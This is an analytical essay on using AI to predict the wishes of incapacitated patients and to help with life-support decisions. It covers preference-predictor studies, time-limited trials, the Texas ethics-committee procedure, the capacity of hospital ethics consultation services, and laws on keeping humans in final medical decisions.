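### Predicting his wishes from other people's answers or his own words

The philosophers Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that the predictor would start with a large survey. People would report their age, education, religion, health, values and experience of illness, and say which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then be used to find patterns in their answers. If Hans could not speak, his doctors would enter his characteristics, and the model might estimate, for example, that 70% of similar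 people would refuse further life support.

Critics objected that this would treat Hans as a typical member of a group. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, defend a personalised version that they first proposed in 2024. They would further train a large language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records and interviews. Doctors and relatives could then question this "digital psychological twin" about the decision.

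The personalised version could also give reasons. In one of Earp and colleagues' examples, it cites a 1990 email in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke, unable to communicate. Earp and colleagues consider the email relevant but not decisive evidence.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The first working machine-learning predictor of patient preferences appeared in September 2025. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They built one model from demographic data, another from information that health records usually contain, and a third that added personal preferences. The best model was 70.6% accurate, and all three predicted the participants' preferences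 more accurately than their partners did.

That is about as accurate as a typical surrogate, who is right two thirds of the time. It is also less impressive if most people want the same thing. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a program that answered "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the personalised version. Fifteen people in Singapore told a system based on GPT-4o what they valued, then considered five situations in which they might need resuscitation. They agreed with the system's recommendation in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%).

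In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Kenny Choo, who led the research, warned against treating the 86.7% agreement as a measure of success, because high agreement could also reflect "acquiescence, automation bias, or simply an agreeable model". Participants recorded their own choice before seeing the system's, but in about 12% of cases they then switched to the system's. If the 86.7% includes those cases, the system predicted only about three quarters of participants' first choices. Asia Research News also reports that the medical situation shaped 76% of choices, so a program with no information about the person might have done nearly as well.

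Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study outside medicine. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical preferences would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the study's 85% is accuracy relative to people's own consistency. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would be right only 68% of the time.

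As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished a full prototype of their design. A researcher at Seattle's Harborview hospital planned to test predictions on real patients and aimed for accuracy of about two thirds, according to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*. The researcher can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and can say whether it was right. Wrongly predicting that Hans would refuse treatment would therefore be as hard to detect as wrongly predicting that he would not wake.

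The second prediction also depends on the first. Suppose Hans would have accepted treatment if his chance of recovery was at least 25%. If the true chance is 30% but the first model estimates it at 10%, even a perfect preference predictor will predict that he would refuse. An AI system should therefore show how its answer about his wishes changes with the prognosis.

### Whether a prediction can respect his autonomy

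One objection is that autonomy means more than getting what one would have chosen. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* distinguishes two ideas of autonomy that doctors may have in mind. The first is making one's own decisions, which neither a predictor nor a surrogate can provide, because Hans neither considers the options nor chooses. The second is that a decision fits the patient's values, and a more accurate prediction respects this better. This is a fair reply as long as the alternative to the predictor is a surrogate. If Hans could be woken enough to answer, no prediction would be a substitute for asking him.

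Relying on statistical predictions would also mean that people with unusual values almost never got what they wanted. If 70% of men like Hans would refuse further treatment, a predictor that always answers "refuse" is wrong about all of the other 30%.

*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which reflects both cultural differences and historical mistrust of medicine. An AI system that predicts patients' wishes could underestimate how many Black and Hispanic patients want treatment if it ignored ethnicity, but if it took ethnicity into account, it might treat a patient's mistrust of doctors as a settled wish for aggressive care.

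Defenders reply that the worst outcome arises only if a hospital follows the statistics by default. If relatives and doctors also contribute what they know, they can recognise when a patient is unusual. Patients seem to want a similar arrangement. In a survey that the German researchers cite, patients supported using a predictor but preferred their surrogate's judgement when the two disagreed.

A personalised predictor should make fewer of these mistakes, but critics fear it could fall back on the majority views in the language model's original training data. Earp and colleagues answer that developers can control how much weight the patient's own material gets, and that only experiments can show whether this works. Critics also doubt that a language model can understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues think it is still useful to know whether Hans would want treatment, even without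 knowing his reasons.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a harder dilemma. If Hans wrote about life support in an email, his family can read the email, which gives more context than a model's summary. If he never wrote anything relevant, the model can only produce a plausible answer that may describe other people. The argument is strongest for clear statements like John's, where a program that found the email and showed it to the family would be more useful than a simulated John. It is weaker when the evidence is small hints scattered across thousands of messages that no family could read in time, though the model's answer is also hard to check in those cases.

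It is also unclear what the predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues want it to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, so it should not reject injections for someone who refused them before only because he feared needles. That seems sensible for needles, but it lets the predictor overrule what a patient would have said. It also makes the predictor harder to test, since researchers can only compare its answers with people's stated choices.

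Many of these objections would be weaker if Hans had checked the predictions while he was well. Earp and colleagues discuss a proposal to have a predictor draft an advance directive, which the person could then correct and approve. The family would later have Hans's own decision, though he might have adopted some of the model's predictions as his own views while reviewing the draft, as some of the participants in Singapore seem to have done.

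### A trial of treatment with a date for review

For Hans, both predictions are likely to be uncertain in the first days. A time-limited trial lets his doctors treat him fully now and decide later, so waiting has the option value discussed earlier. Unlike simply continuing treatment, a trial requires the doctors and family to agree in advance on the date of the review, which changes would count as improvement, and what will happen if there are none.

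Hans's trial could last seven days. Doctors would record an EEG on the first day, because about 50% of patients who go on to have a poor outcome show the worst patterns at 12 hours, but only 20% do at 36 hours. They would examine him after 72 hours and scan his brain between days two and seven, when a scan is most informative. Meanwhile, his family could look for anything he had said or written about life support. If he began to follow commands, treatment would continue. If he had at least two of the guideline signs and his family believed he would not want to go on, the doctors would withdraw life support. If the family and doctors disagreed, they could take the dispute to an ethics committee.

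A rough calculation shows why the first few days of waiting matter most. Suppose Hans has a 10% chance of a recovery he would value, and losing that recovery counts as 100 points of harm. Withdrawing treatment at once then causes 10 points of harm on average. In Elmer and colleagues' data, about three quarters of the patients who recovered had woken within four days. If doctors wait four days and withdraw treatment only if he is still unconscious, the expected harm from a lost recovery falls to 2.5 points. Four days of treatment add 2 points at the earlier illustrative rate of half a point a day, for a total of 4.5. Waiting another four days could prevent at most 2.5 more points of harm and would add nearly 2.

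But the self-fulfilling prophecy also affects the three-quarters figure. If doctors withdrew treatment on day two from a patient who would have woken on day six, the data do not include that late recovery. The true share who wake after four days may therefore be higher, so a hospital should be cautious about using such data to justify a short trial.

An AI system could update its prognosis daily during the trial, but it should not be able to end the trial early. It could help by asking for an earlier review if Hans improved or his other organs began to fail.

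### When waiting does harm

Waiting is not always the safe choice. If Hans had clearly refused life support in these circumstances, each day of continued life support would go against his wishes. Waiting longer would also not help him if several of his organs were failing irreversibly. The fever trial's protocol lets doctors withdraw treatment before 72 hours if they discover an advance directive or an advanced illness that rules out further care, or if irreversible failure of several organs makes continuing unethical.

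Waiting can also remove the option of letting Hans die. While he depends on a ventilator, removing it will probably end his life. If he starts to breathe by himself without regaining consciousness, he may survive for years in a condition he would have rejected. Of the 714 patients in Elmer and colleagues' study who left hospital alive, 94 were persistently unresponsive. A few of them may have recovered later or been aware without being able to show it. But a family that believes Hans would have dreaded surviving this way has a reason to hold the review on time.

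Waiting also occupies a bed that another patient may need. Thoral and colleagues note that continuing intensive treatment in every situation may not serve the patient or society, given its cost.

### What German doctors would accept

*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* reports a survey of 200 anaesthetists and 200 internists in Germany about a preference predictor built into their hospital's software. The predictor would advise doctors or surrogates when a patient had no valid advance directive and nobody knew much about the patient's wishes. The doctors were hesitant but did not reject the idea. They thought it could relieve surrogates' stress, and had mixed views on whether it would be accurate.

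More than 70% fully agreed that they would want to retrace how the program reached its result. This could be easier with a predictor based on a few survey questions than with a language model trained on a patient's emails.

In their written comments, 122 doctors mentioned faster decisions as a benefit and 88 mentioned objectivity. Speed matters little for a patient like Hans, whose doctors should wait for days anyway. The most common worry, which 146 doctors raised, was that decisions would become less human. Another 55 feared that colleagues would rely on the program too much, and only 46 mentioned wrong predictions. One doctor defended a patient's right to be irrational, which a program designed to find the patient's deeper values might not respect.

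The doctors were recruited online and were probably more comfortable with technology than most of their colleagues, so German doctors in general may be more sceptical. The participants were clearly more positive about human ethics services. About 82% worked in hospitals with such a service, and 59% of those doctors had used it. Among doctors without access, 92% wanted it. One doctor said that a case discussion lets the team and relatives step back from pressures of time and money and ask whether the patient would want what they are doing.

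## Disputed life support in Texas: escalation to colleagues and ethics committees

If Hans's doctors and family disagreed about his life support, they could ask an ethics committee. In most places the committee would only advise them, but under the Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999, doctors may withdraw life support that a family wants if the committee agrees that the treatment is medically inappropriate and nobody else will take over the patient's care.

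### The procedure since 2023

Lawmakers amended the act in 2023. The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Procedure if Not Effectuating Directive or Treatment Decision for Certain Patients* (2023) sets out the steps, which apply only to patients who lack capacity or cannot communicate:

1. The attending doctor refuses to follow the patient's advance directive or the surrogate's decision. A committee must review the refusal, without that doctor as a member, and the patient stays on life support during the review.
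2. The hospital gives the surrogate written notice at least seven days before the committee meets, unless both sides agree in writing to waive this. The doctor must now make a reasonable effort to find another doctor or hospital willing to provide the treatment.
3. At the meeting, the surrogate can argue for the treatment and bring close relatives and up to four other people, including a lawyer. The committee then deliberates without the family or the treating clinicians.
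4. The surrogate receives a written decision with an explanation.
5. If the committee sides with the doctor, life support continues for another 25 days while the search for a transfer goes on. If a breathing tube through the neck or a feeding tube would make another hospital more likely to accept the patient, the 25 days normally start after that operation.
6. After the 25th day, doctors may withdraw life support. They must still relieve pain and, with some exceptions, provide artificial nutrition and fluids.

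The Texas Hospital Association's *HB 3162 Explainer* (2023) gives the old waiting period as ten days, compared with 25 now, and the association's slides give the old notice period as 48 hours. The minimum time from notice to withdrawal has therefore risen from 12 days to 32.

The committee must consider the patient's well-being but may not judge the patient's quality of life. It considers whether the treatment would:

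- prolong dying or hasten death
- cause severe pain that outweighs the benefit
- seriously worsen other life-threatening problems
- fit the prevailing standard of care
- contradict the patient's documented wishes

Hans's doctors expected him to have a very poor quality of life, but a Texas committee could not use that as a reason. The committee would also have trouble using METHAD, which takes an estimate of future quality of life as an input.

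At the earlier illustrative rate of half a point a day, 32 more days on the ventilator would do the 85-year-old man 16 points of harm. The procedure would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a mistaken withdrawal by more than 16 percentage points. But that rate is based on the assumption that he would not want the treatment, which the family often disputes. If he would have wanted every chance, the extra days do him much less harm.

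### The dispute over Tinslee Lewis

The best-known dispute under the act, over the care of Tinslee Lewis, began before the amendment. She was born in February 2019 with a severe heart defect and by that autumn depended on a ventilator at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth.

 

Her doctors believed that she would not recover and that the treatment was making her suffer, but her mother wanted it to continue. The hospital's committee sided with the doctors at the end of October, and treatment could have stopped ten days later.

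A judge ordered the hospital to continue life support. An appeals court ruled for the mother in July 2020, and Tinslee went home in April 2022, aged three. If the doctors had withdrawn the ventilator in 2019, nobody would have learned that she could live long enough to go home, though her survival does not show that they were wrong about her suffering.

### Criticisms and defences

One objection is that the hospital reviews its own doctor's decision. The attending doctor cannot sit on the committee, but the procedure does not require any members from outside the hospital. A judge can extend the 25 days only if there is a reasonable expectation of finding another provider, so the judge does not decide whether the committee was right. Tinslee's mother had more success by challenging the procedure itself as unconstitutional, but few families have the lawyers to do this.

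Critics also fear that committees will undervalue disabled or elderly patients. A 2021 bill in the Texas Legislature, *S.B. No. 1381*, would have barred doctors and committees from refusing life support because they placed a lesser value on extending a patient's life. The 2023 ban on judging quality of life partly addresses this concern. The Texas Medical Association's *'Fighting Our Best'* reports that shaping the 2023 bill took a dozen meetings of three to five hours each, with Texas Right to Life among the participants.

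The main defence is that doctors should not have to keep giving treatment they believe only harms the patient. Another 2021 bill in the Texas Legislature said that, subject to the committee procedure, the act does not require care that violates a provider's ethical duties. The procedure also gives families notice, a hearing and written reasons, which they might not get from an informal decision.

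The search for a transfer can also provide outside opinions, but a refusal is weak evidence about the prognosis. If 20 hospitals decline a patient, their doctors may agree that treatment is futile, or the hospitals may have no free bed or doubt that anyone will pay. The hospital treating the patient must tell the family which facilities declined and pass on any reasons they gave.

The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Liability for Failure to Effectuate Directive* protects doctors and hospitals that follow the procedure from civil liability, criminal liability and discipline by their licensing board. This gives them a strong reason to follow every step. It also means that a wrong decision may leave nobody accountable if the procedure was followed.

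### How hospitals handle ethics consultations

Most ethics consultations are less formal. Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021) surveyed a random sample of hospitals for *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* and estimated that American hospitals handle about 68,000 cases a year. The median hospital with a consultation service handled only three. Small teams usually handle cases at 65% of hospitals with an active service, individual consultants at 19% and full committees at 16%.

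Doctors make up 24% of the people who perform ethics consultations and nurses 23%, followed by social workers, chaplains and administrators. Lay people account for about 4% and professional ethicists for 2%. Only 8% of all consultants have completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, and 41% learned without formal supervision.

Large hospitals handle many more ethics consultations. *The Clinical Ethics Consultation Benchmarking Collaborative Initial Findings* (Health Care Ethics USA, 2024) counted 9,759 consultations at 330 hospitals in 2021, or about 3.5 per 1,000 admissions. Hospitals with more than 500 beds averaged almost 160 a year. Fox and colleagues had found an average of about 75 at hospitals of that size. The later average may be higher partly because hospitals volunteered their data for that count.

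Good ethics services respond quickly. *The Ongoing Journey of Data Visualization in Ascension* (Health Care Ethics USA, 2023) reports that staff at Ascension, a Catholic hospital network, acknowledge 99% of requests about specific patients within 24 hours. They begin work on 77% the same day and on another 14% the next day. *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults* reports that at the University of California, Irvine, the ethics and treating teams usually met within 24 hours, and urgent consultations could take place at night or on weekends.

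Families may find it harder to get help. In *Parents Struggle to Contact Ethics Consultants* (2022), researchers tried to reach ethicists at 190 children's hospitals the way a parent would. The problems they encountered included having to call repeatedly, long waits and unreturned messages.

It is less clear how consistent the advice is. Fox and colleagues found that services recommended a single best course in 46% of cases and a range of acceptable options in 50%. But 15% of services never recommended a single course and 8% always did. Two hospitals could therefore agree about a patient and still give the family very different answers. The survey did not test whether hospitals would agree, but a hospital could do so by giving the same anonymised cases to its own committee and another hospital's.

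### Whether consultation helps patients

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Schneiderman and colleagues (2003), *Effect of Ethics Consultations on Nonbeneficial Life-Sustaining Treatments in the Intensive Care Setting*. They studied 551 patients whose care involved a conflict over values, in seven American hospitals. They offered ethics consultations for about half and left the others to usual care.

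Mortality did not differ significantly between the groups. Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent about 1.4 fewer days in intensive care and three fewer days in hospital. Most clinicians and surrogates who took part found the consultations helpful.

This suggests consultations shortened treatment for people who were going to die anyway. But a trial of this size could miss a mortality difference of several percentage points. At half a point a day, 1.4 fewer days of unwanted treatment is worth 0.7 points. If consultation caused one more patient in 100 to lose a recovery worth 100 points, the average loss would be 1 point, which is more than that benefit. The consultants only gave advice, so the trial does not show what happens when a committee has the power Texas gives it.

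### A colleague, a second physician, a specialist team or a committee

The options differ in more than speed. The times for the first three below are rough estimates.

| | Speed | Errors it can catch | The patient's voice | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague on duty | Minutes | Slips, overlooked test results | Mostly what is in the notes | The treating doctor |
| Independent second physician | Half an hour to a day | Wrong diagnosis or prognosis | Can examine the patient and speak to the family | The treating doctor, with the second physician responsible for the opinion |
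| Specialist team | An hour if on call, otherwise days | Unsuitable treatment, missed alternatives | Depends on whether somebody contacts the family | The team, though responsibility can become unclear |
| Ethics committee | About a day for advice, a month or more in Texas | Ignored wishes, unexamined value judgements | The surrogate may attend and speak in Texas | The treating doctor if it advises; possibly nobody in Texas |

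Escalating to a colleague is sometimes better than escalating to a committee. If the system has confused two patients' records, a nurse at the bedside may notice within seconds, while a committee could spend an hour discussing the wrong history. But a second physician who confirms a poor prognosis cannot tell the family how much weight to give a small chance of recovery.

The second doctor also needs to be independent. Texas has a shorter process for a patient who returns to the same hospital within six months of a decision that life support was inappropriate. The hospital can skip the notice, the meeting and the 25 days if the attending doctor and a consulting doctor record that the patient has not improved. The consulting doctor must belong to the hospital's committee, and so may have taken part in the first decision. The shorter process is a reasonable way to check whether the patient's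 condition has changed, but it gives the family no new chance to present evidence of the patient's wishes.

Even a committee may hear more from clinicians than from patients and their relatives. In *Clinical ethics and the quality initiative* (2008), 91% of patients in ethics consultations lacked decision-making capacity. Fox and colleagues found that 91% of ethics consultation services often or always spoke individually with clinical staff, but 70% did so with patients or relatives. Only a quarter required anyone to notify the patient or surrogate before a consultation.

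### The Ethical Heart Team

Hospitals already use heart teams, in which surgeons, cardiologists and other specialists choose a treatment together. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, propose that such a team should put an AI system's output through four "gates" before acting on it:

- **Applicability:** has anyone validated the system for patients and hospitals like this one?
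- **Epistemic sufficiency:** does the team know enough about the system's uncertainty and failures to rely on it?
- **Equity and downstream consequence:** could bias in the system deny this patient treatment?
- **Human deliberation and patient alignment:** does the output fit the full clinical picture and the patient's goals?

In one example, a model predicts that a patient with advanced heart failure is likely to die after a transplant. The medical team checks whether the model was validated for choosing transplant candidates, which facts led to the prediction, and whether it overestimates risk for patients like this one. The team then compares the prediction with the other treatments and with what the patient wants. If the final decision differs materially from the system's recommendation, the doctors record why.

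The transplant example shows why a prediction alone should not rule out surgery. A high risk of death after surgery may still be lower than the risk without it, and comparing the two requires a judgement about what the patient would accept. Leivaditis and colleagues also warn that a surgeon who repeatedly ignores a well-validated system for no good reason may be acting irresponsibly.

The framework adjusts scrutiny to a decision's consequences and reversibility, but its gates do not include urgency. A hospital could partly solve this by doing most of the work for the first three gates before it starts using a system. At the bedside, the team would then only have to check whether the patient is unusual and discuss what to do. Nobody has tested the framework prospectively, so it is unknown whether it improves decisions or how long it takes.

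### The same conflict with two hours or three days to act

Suppose a sedated 70-year-old woman has a failing heart. Two years ago she signed a directive refusing "prolonged life support", but her son wants doctors to do everything they can. The next step would be extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body does the work of the heart and lungs. At 3 a.m., an AI system finds the directive in her records and flags the conflict.

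In the first version, she will die unless ECMO starts within two hours. Suppose a colleague needs 10 minutes to consider the case, a second physician 30 and the specialist team 60. Consulting them one after another would leave only 20 minutes to connect the machine, while consulting them at the same time would leave an hour. The system should therefore alert all of them at once and show them the directive's exact words. Somebody should also phone the son.

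The doctors then have to decide whether "prolonged" covers a few days on ECMO. If wrongly starting ECMO does 10 points of harm and wrongly withholding it does 100, they should start unless they are more than about 91% sure that she meant to refuse it. The wording is probably too vague for them to be that sure, so they should start ECMO as a time-limited trial. If the directive had clearly refused ECMO in this situation, they should follow it without any calculation.

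*Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* (Vicent, Salguero-Bodes and colleagues, 2026) describes how even preparing an ECMO circuit can make a team feel committed to continuing, which makes it harder to stop later. The doctors should therefore write down the review date and the criteria for stopping before they connect the machine, and ask for an ethics consultation that morning.

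In the second version, drugs are keeping her stable and the decision can wait three days, so the system can put the case on the morning list without waking anybody. If the ethics service responds as quickly as Ascension's, a consultant would probably start work by the second day. Meanwhile, the doctors could lighten her sedation and ask her what she wants. To avoid automation bias, a cardiologist who has not treated her could examine her before reading the system's output. Her son and friends may remember why she signed the directive.

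The formal Texas procedure would take too long for either version, because the notice period alone is seven days. If her son requested life support on her behalf and her doctors refused, they would still have to provide it during the review.

The system also needs information about how long the decision can wait. If it flagged both versions of the case as "high priority," it would either wake people unnecessarily or leave a dying woman's case until morning.

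### How escalations fill a committee's week

According to *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*, ethics programmes at hospitals with at least 500 beds have an average of 104 person-hours a week, spread over about 21 people. These hours also have to cover teaching and policy work. If half of them, 52 hours, are available for consultations, and each consultation takes four people three hours each, then at 160 consultations a year, or about three a week, the service already uses 36 of those 52 hours.

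Now suppose an AI system reviews 57 intensive care patients once a day, or about 400 treatment plans a week, and escalates some of them to the ethics service:

| Share of plans escalated | Total cases a week | Hours needed | Share of available time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 36 | 69% |
| 0.25% | 4 | 48 | 92% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 60 | 115% |
| 1% | 7 | 84 | 162% |
| 5% | 23 | 276 | 531% |

The service reaches capacity when the system escalates about one plan in 300. If the system escalates 1% of plans, the service falls behind by nearly three cases a week. After four weeks, about 11 cases would be waiting, and a new one would wait two and a half weeks if the service took cases in order.

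The harm of delay (D) and the burden of review (c) in the deferral rule therefore depend on how often the system defers. A system that evaluates each patient separately will miss this, because each escalation may seem worthwhile even when together they make the queue dangerously long. It should raise its threshold for escalating as the queue grows, except for irreversible decisions that only the committee can settle. It should also combine repeated alerts about the same patient into one case.

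Most hospitals have much less capacity. The median ethics programme has nine person-hours a week. On the same assumptions, that is not enough for one consultation a week, even if the programme does nothing else.

### Standing policies, on-call ethicists and later review

A standing policy settles a common type of case in advance. For example, a hospital could decide that when a directive is ambiguous and the patient will otherwise die within hours, doctors should start treatment and review it after 72 hours. Vicent and colleagues recommend that routine care include time-limited trials and "ethical pause points", at which staff reassess the goals of treatment.

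At an escalation rate of 1%, standing policies would have to settle about two thirds of the new cases to keep the service within its 52 hours. Staff must still be able to escalate an unusual case that a policy appears to cover.

Some policies require an ethics consultation in certain situations, which can provoke resentment. In *The wide variability in ethics consult mandates*, Tim Lahey, who directs clinical ethics at the University of Vermont Medical Center, worries about clinicians seeing ethicists as "outsiders who police people or add inefficiency". An AI system that automatically requests consultations would have the same effect as a mandate, so it might be better if the system suggested a consultation to the treating team and contacted the ethics service itself only when an irreversible step is about to happen.

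An on-call ethicist can respond at night and uses less staff time than a team. If one ethicist could handle each new case in four hours instead of 12, the four extra cases a week would take 16 hours, which would just fit the time available. One ethicist would bring fewer perspectives, so a small team should review difficult cases the next day. True emergencies seem too rare to justify a separate rota at every hospital, but neighbouring hospitals could share an ethicist. A member of one hospital's ethics service, quoted in an article by Stacey Kusterbeck, says that meetings seldom have to happen within hours.

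Reviewing a case after the patient has died can still improve the policy for later patients. Only 19% of the services that Fox and colleagues surveyed had a formal process for evaluating their work, down from 28% in 2000. Some of the services with a formal process relied entirely on their own members to review past cases.

Texas now requires hospitals to report each case to the state within 180 days of the written notice. The state's first report, Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025), covers September to December 2023 and records no cases. Cases may still have occurred in that period, because even a report on a case from the first day would not have been due until the end of February 2024.

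The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Reporting Requirements Regarding Ethics or Medical Committee Processes* requires hospitals to report details including how long each stage took, whether the patient was transferred or died, and the patient's age, sex, race and insurance. Over several years, these reports could show whether doctors invoke the procedure more often against uninsured patients. But hospitals do not have to report whether the committee agreed with the doctor, so the state cannot tell from the reports how often committees change a decision.

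## Laws and professional rules that reserve decisions for humans

The Texas statute determines who may settle a dispute over life support. Other laws and professional rules address whether a machine may make such a decision. Some always reserve certain decisions for humans, while others let human involvement vary with the risk.

### UNESCO's call for final human determination

One of the broadest fixed rules is in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the United Nations agency's member states adopted in November 2021. Three passages apply to medical decisions, and their wording differs:

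| Part of the Recommendation | Decisions covered | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Irreversible, hard to reverse, or possibly life and death | Final human determination "should apply" |
| Human oversight | Life and death | "As a rule", people should not cede these to AI systems |
| Health | All diagnosis and treatment | Humans should "always" take the final decision |

The health passage is the strictest. Read literally, it covers hay fever tablets as well as ventilators, so the later phases of Utah's waiver would conflict with it. The oversight passage is more permissive. It allows people to cede control to an AI system in limited contexts because the system is effective, provided that humans keep ultimate responsibility.

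UNESCO's Recommendation does not define "final human determination". The phrase could mean that a doctor must approve each action just before it happens. It could also cover a cardiologist who implants a defibrillator and so authorizes its shocks months in advance. The Recommendation also doesn't specify which human should decide, or how much that person must know about the case.

States apply the Recommendation voluntarily, so it binds a hospital only if the hospital's country has written it into law. Under it, states should make sure that responsibility for an AI system can always be traced to a person or an existing legal entity, such as a company.

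### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding. Article 14 requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
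- interrupt the system safely

A separate article requires organisations that use such a system, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these rules requires a doctor to approve every decision. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so it may be enough for a person to monitor the system and be able to intervene. Article 14 has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until two people have separately confirmed it. Article 14 has no equivalent rule for withdrawing life support, so a regulator who wanted to require prior approval for withdrawals would have to argue that no weaker measure matches the risk.

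Most medical AI falls under the AI Act through the EU's law on medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. That includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The device law puts software in its strictest class if the decisions it informs could cause death or an irreversible decline in health. The AI Act separately lists systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk.

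A program that predicts whether a patient would want life support may fall outside these categories because it arguably doesn't diagnose or treat a disease, although a wrong prediction could contribute to a death.

Article 14 was due to apply to emergency triage systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission had also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 14 would not apply to them directly.

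EU data protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. But according to *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, regulations often seem to be based on the assumption that adding a human combines the strengths of people and machines, while leaving unclear what that human is supposed to do.

### Insurers in California and the Medicare pilot

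California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when a health insurer uses software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

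The law lets software approve care quickly while a human handles refusals. This is sensible because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can deprive the patient of treatment. An appeal can reverse the refusal, but not the harm from a cancer that grew in the meantime. The law covers only insurers that California regulates, which excludes Medicare and many large employers' plans.

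In January 2026, Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Technology companies in six states use AI to help review requests for certain procedures, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis, but a licensed clinician must make any recommendation to refuse payment. The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so they benefit when their clinicians agree with a proposed refusal.

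A clinician's approval can mean very little when software proposes the refusals. A clinician who receives 200 proposed refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, hardly enough to read a patient's history. A regulator could compare how often clinicians overturn the software's proposals with how often appeals overturn the clinicians. If clinicians changed 1% of the proposals and appeals reversed 40% of the refusals, the clinicians would probably be adding little. The comparison would be imperfect, because patients tend to appeal the refusals that look most mistaken.

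The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the AMA opposes substituting autonomous or semiautonomous AI for physician review of coverage. The AMA's policies also call for regulations that would put physicians in charge of any use of AI in health care. The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in reserving work for them, though this doesn't make its arguments wrong.

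### The case for a fixed rule

Many supporters of a fixed rule care most about accountability. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School made this argument in the Annals of Internal Medicine in October 2026. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. Patients often differ from the people in clinical trials or have different goals, so a doctor may be right to depart from the textbook treatment, and somebody must be accountable for that decision.

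*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) quotes the claim that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A doctor who expects to see the patient again also considers how to preserve their relationship if things go badly.

Having something to lose can also distort a doctor's judgement. In *When can we Kick (Some) Humans “Out of the Loop”?*, Muyskens, Ma and colleagues (2024) cite research on medical liability finding that doctors can reduce their legal risk by accepting an AI system's advice to provide standard care. A doctor who thinks an unusual patient needs something else therefore has a legal reason to follow the system anyway. Parsons and Rodman want doctors to be free to depart from the standard answer in such cases.

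Their argument also rules out review that is only a formality. They hold that a decision is a clinician's own only if the clinician still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who signs 200 forms a day has a stake in the outcomes but is not reasoning about each decision.

The AMA's liability framework of October 2026 assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the organisations that use the tools. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's view that doctors should not be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when much of the technology is outside their control. The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Such clauses can make a customer pay for claims that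 arise from the vendor's product.

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that some doctors want further protection. Protecting them from liability for AI defects they could not have noticed fits the accountability argument, but also protecting them when they review carelessly would undermine it, because they would keep the authority to decide without having to answer for how they used it.

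In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue that, as an extension of informed consent, patients may claim a right to know that an autonomous system is diagnosing them, to refuse it, or to seek human review. One of their examples is tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software can classify chest X-rays without a trained human reader on site. They write that patients are not told about the software and have no formal way to ask a clinician to check the result. If the software misses an active infection, the patient may go home untreated and infect others.

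Telling these patients about the software would be easy. Human review is harder to provide because the clinics use the software to make up for a shortage of radiologists. A patient who had to wait two months for a radiologist would benefit from a right to human review only if they could start treatment or have another test in the meantime.

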